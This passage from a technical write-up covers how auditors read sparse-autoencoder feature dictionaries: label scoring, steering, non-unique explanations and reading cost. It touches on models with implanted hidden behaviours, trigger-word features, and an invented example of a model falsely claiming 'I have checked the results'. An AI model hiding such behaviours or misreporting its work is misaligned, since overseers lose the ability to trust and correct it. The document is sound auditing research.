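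Finally, the auditor can estimate how often the whole procedure succeeds by trying it on models with known hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, with behaviours including hidden loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model with the reward-model objective. The person searching shouldn't know which behaviour each model has, and should also audit other models without the SAE, using simpler methods such as semantic search. The share of behaviours found gives a rough success rate for the calculation above, although implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

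## What a mismatch means for reading a feature dictionary

Even a complete dictionary helps an auditor only if the auditor can read it. Reading can mean predicting when a feature will be active, knowing what it does to the model's output, or understanding an activation by interpreting its active features one at a time. It is easy to predict when a feature for the token "ness" will be active, but that doesn't show how the feature affects the output. A feature for a topic may match no MDL segment and still be readable in all three senses.

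### How automatic labelling works

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded where features were active in 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed 40 short passages with the active tokens marked to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a label. They scored each label by how accurately a model could use it to predict the feature's activity in other passages.

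In simulation scoring, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Human ratings of the labels for 81 features had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

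Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were precise but often failed to cover weaker activations, while labels based on a wide sample of passages could be too vague.

Scores for individual features can also change a lot from one run to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each experiment on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one step at a time. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they changed only the random draw of passages, the share for detection scores was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and for fuzzing scores it was 0.35 and 0.16. For detection and simulation, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as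 expected by chance.

Average scores were much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An auditor can therefore put some trust in an average, but shouldn't discard a feature because its label scored badly once.

### Why single-token features score well

If a feature is active only on the token "papers", the label "the word 'papers'" predicts its activity almost perfectly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* measures how specific features are by the entropy of their activity across tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In versions of Pythia-6.9B with random weights, features with lower entropy tended to have higher fuzzing scores. This link was weaker in the trained model, where some features responded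 to many tokens and still had accurate labels, which makes them better evidence of learning than single-token features.

A label can also make a token feature seem more meaningful than it is. One feature in the untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or Asics shoes, but its label began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another feature, in a model with random weights, was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen". An auditor looking for religious bias might pick out this feature, even though it shows only that the word is present.

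Paulo and colleagues note that a label that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and less well on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Comparing the two scores can help expose this problem.

### What features do to the output

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates a feature's role from the model's weights, without running any text. Comparing the feature's encoder weights with the input vector of every token shows which tokens tend to activate it. Comparing its decoder direction with the output vectors shows which next tokens it makes more likely. Two further comparisons, with the attention heads of the next layer, show whether the feature changes where a position attends and how much attention it receives.

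They call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Averaged over layers, 24.0 per cent of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 per cent of those in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests for output tokens.

These percentages depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold so that half the features passed at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, 12.5 per cent of features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50 per cent would if the tests always agreed. Features that don't pass all three may still be readable, since a topic feature might promote many words with different spellings.

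Removing features did have the predicted effects, however. When Liu and Deng removed semantic features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of each feature's top token changed more than it did for a matched non-semantic feature in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Removing features that seemed to focus attention on a few targets changed that attention far more than removing matched features did, with median ratios of 43 or more. A label based on passages where such a feature is active could be accurate but miss its role in attention.

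*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also found that features linked to input tokens are rarely the ones that control output. The study compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens its direction favours, and tested whether strengthening the feature made the favoured tokens more likely. A Gemma feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

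An input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate a feature differ from the ones it promotes. It may still be possible to predict when the feature is active. The "hair" feature, for example, might be active just before the model writes about hair. An auditor would need one description of when such a feature is active and another of what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how easily a model could recognise a feature's effect on generated text.

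### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Steering means strengthening a feature while the model writes, to push its output towards a concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether SAEs with better labels are also better for steering. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 features.

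The interpretability score was a model's accuracy at using labels to predict which passages activate a feature. For steering, a model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so failure on any one gave a low score.

Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. For an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero.

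Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores at least roughly doubled, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, but their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08. The interpretability score still covered the whole SAE, while the new steering score covered only the selected features, so the drop doesn't show that the best steering features are hard to interpret. Comparing both scores feature by feature would be a better test.

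Successful steering also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training did surprisingly well at editing particular facts in a model.

### Two explanations of one activation

Reading features one at a time relies on independent additivity, but it also assumes that there is a single correct list of active features. Simple algebra shows that there may be more than one. Suppose a dictionary contains directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, where

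d₃ = d₂ − αd₁

and α is greater than −1. An activation x = d₁ + d₂ then has a second exact description:

x = (1 + α)d₁ + d₃

Both descriptions use two features and have no error, so they tie on L0 and reconstruction error. Scaling d₃ to length one would change its strength but not the argument. A penalty on total strength would usually break the tie, but TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and the description with the lower total isn't necessarily easier to understand.

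A public Gemma 2 dictionary with about 16,000 features has three that roughly fit this pattern, with α around 0.01. Neuronpedia's labels link the first two to symbols and the third to expressing inability. With α this small, the second and third directions would be nearly identical if the relation held closely. The example is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistent labels than of two truly different explanations.

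*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every feature has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. It also gives conditions that nearly rule out such alternatives. The main condition is that, for combinations of features that actually occur, the reconstruction must have about the same magnitude as the vector of feature strengths. The example above breaks this condition because αd₁ − d₂ + d₃ equals zero even though the strengths aren't all zero.

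Different descriptions may often lead to similar conclusions in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, kept one Llama dictionary fixed and recalculated the feature strengths without increasing the reconstruction error. They used a group of features to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original strengths, this worked on 175 of 304 inputs. With the new strengths, scaled so that the total change was equally large, it failed on 11 of those inputs and worked on one other. When they instead matched the overall effect on the model's predictions, all 304 outcomes agreed. But the new descriptions could use only features that were already active, so this was a mild test.

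### Does the shortest code give the more readable explanation?

The MDL remedy is to choose the description that takes fewer bits. If α is 3, the second description needs d₁ at a strength of 4 instead of 1. If 4 is an unusual strength for that feature, it has a longer codeword, so the first description may be shorter. Counting bits therefore gives a reason to choose one description over the other, which L0 doesn't, although two descriptions can still tie.

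An invented example shows how the shorter description can be the less useful one. Suppose d₁ stands for test results, d₂ for false claims and d₃ for formal reports. A strength of 1 takes 2 bits for d₁ and a strength of 4 takes 6. The false-claim feature is active on one token in 10,000, so naming it takes 13.3 bits, while the formal-report feature is active on one in 100 and takes 6.6. If everything else takes equally many bits, the totals are

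test results + false claims: 2 + 13.3 = 15.3 bits

test results + formal reports: 6 + 6.6 = 12.6 bits

The MDL rule selects the second description, which leaves out the false claim. If both features were equally common, it would select the first. The rule tends to select common features at their usual strengths, which may often be easier to understand, but the number of bits doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the labels. No published study seems to have tested whether readers prefer the explanations that MDL selects. An auditor could test this by showing people both descriptions and asking them to predict the model's next words or its response to an intervention.

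### How much there is to read

Bloom's layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small has 65 active features per token, so a 200-token answer has 13,000 feature activations. At five seconds each, an auditor would need about 18 hours to read them for that one layer. Many features recur, so the auditor would have fewer distinct labels to learn, but would still need to check where each feature is active.

Grouping tokens can reduce this work. Suppose the answer has 150 words, or 50 phrases of four tokens each:

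| What the auditor reads | Activations | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 13,000 | 18 hours |
| Last token of each word | 9,750 | 13.5 hours |
| Last token of each phrase | 3,250 | 4.5 hours |
| Five strongest features per phrase | 250 | 21 minutes |

Reading the last token makes sense because models often combine a word's tokens there. But most of the reduction in the final row comes from ignoring weaker features, which may include the one the auditor needs.

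Grouping tokens into phrases could also hide a feature that is active only in the middle of a phrase. In "I have checked the results", a feature for false claims might be active only on "checked". Reading only the last token would miss it, and averaging across the phrase would weaken it. Recording each feature's highest strength within the phrase would preserve it, as long as the auditor could still see which token was responsible.

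Using MDL segments as groups would show an auditor more detail in unfamiliar passages, because the segments tend to be long where the wording is common and short where it is unusual. But it would also make each of the model's stock phrases a single group, even if the model sometimes used the phrase dishonestly.

Another option is to group features with similar directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions resemble a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Listing such features together could make feature splitting easier to handle. It would not reliably solve absorption, because a feature that has absorbed a concept can point in a very different direction from the probe, as the feature for "short" did.

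### Are MDL segments themselves readable?

Readers can easily see where a segment occurs, but not always what it means. Most can make sense of "united states" and "ness", but not of fragments such as "ed by the", and splitting the surname Callan into "call" and "an" is misleading. Some long segments, such as idioms, are easier to interpret than their parts.

Matching more segments therefore doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more readable. Before using segments as a standard of readability, the auditor should remove unstable ones, then show people each remaining segment in several sentences and ask what it means. Segments that fail this test can still be useful for measuring coverage, but a feature that matches one may need a better label than the string.

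### When a token-shaped feature is useful evidence

An auditor should treat a feature that seems to follow one token as evidence about the model only if it reveals something that the text doesn't. There are two ways to check:

- **Change the context or the wording.** The feature is informative if it distinguishes between uses of the same token, or if it is also active on other words with the same meaning.
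- **Remove the feature.** It is informative if removal changes the behaviour under investigation more than removing equally strong control features does, on several different prompts.

Passing the first check shows that the feature carries information about context or meaning, but only passing the second shows that the model uses this information in the behaviour under investigation.

For example, a feature in the trained Pythia-6.9B was active on "Development" in the phrase "Economic Development" in all three of its published top examples. If it is also active on "child development", it may track only the word. If it is inactive there but active on "business growth", it probably tracks an economic concept. The second check is needed to find out whether that concept affects the model's advice about a company.

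A feature that fails both checks is weak evidence, even if its label scores well. If removing it changes only the probability of its own token, the model may use it for spelling or copying, which seldom matters to an audit. Suspected trigger words are an exception to the first check. A feature active on every occurrence of one rare string and nothing else could be the most important one in the dictionary if removing it stops a hidden behaviour.
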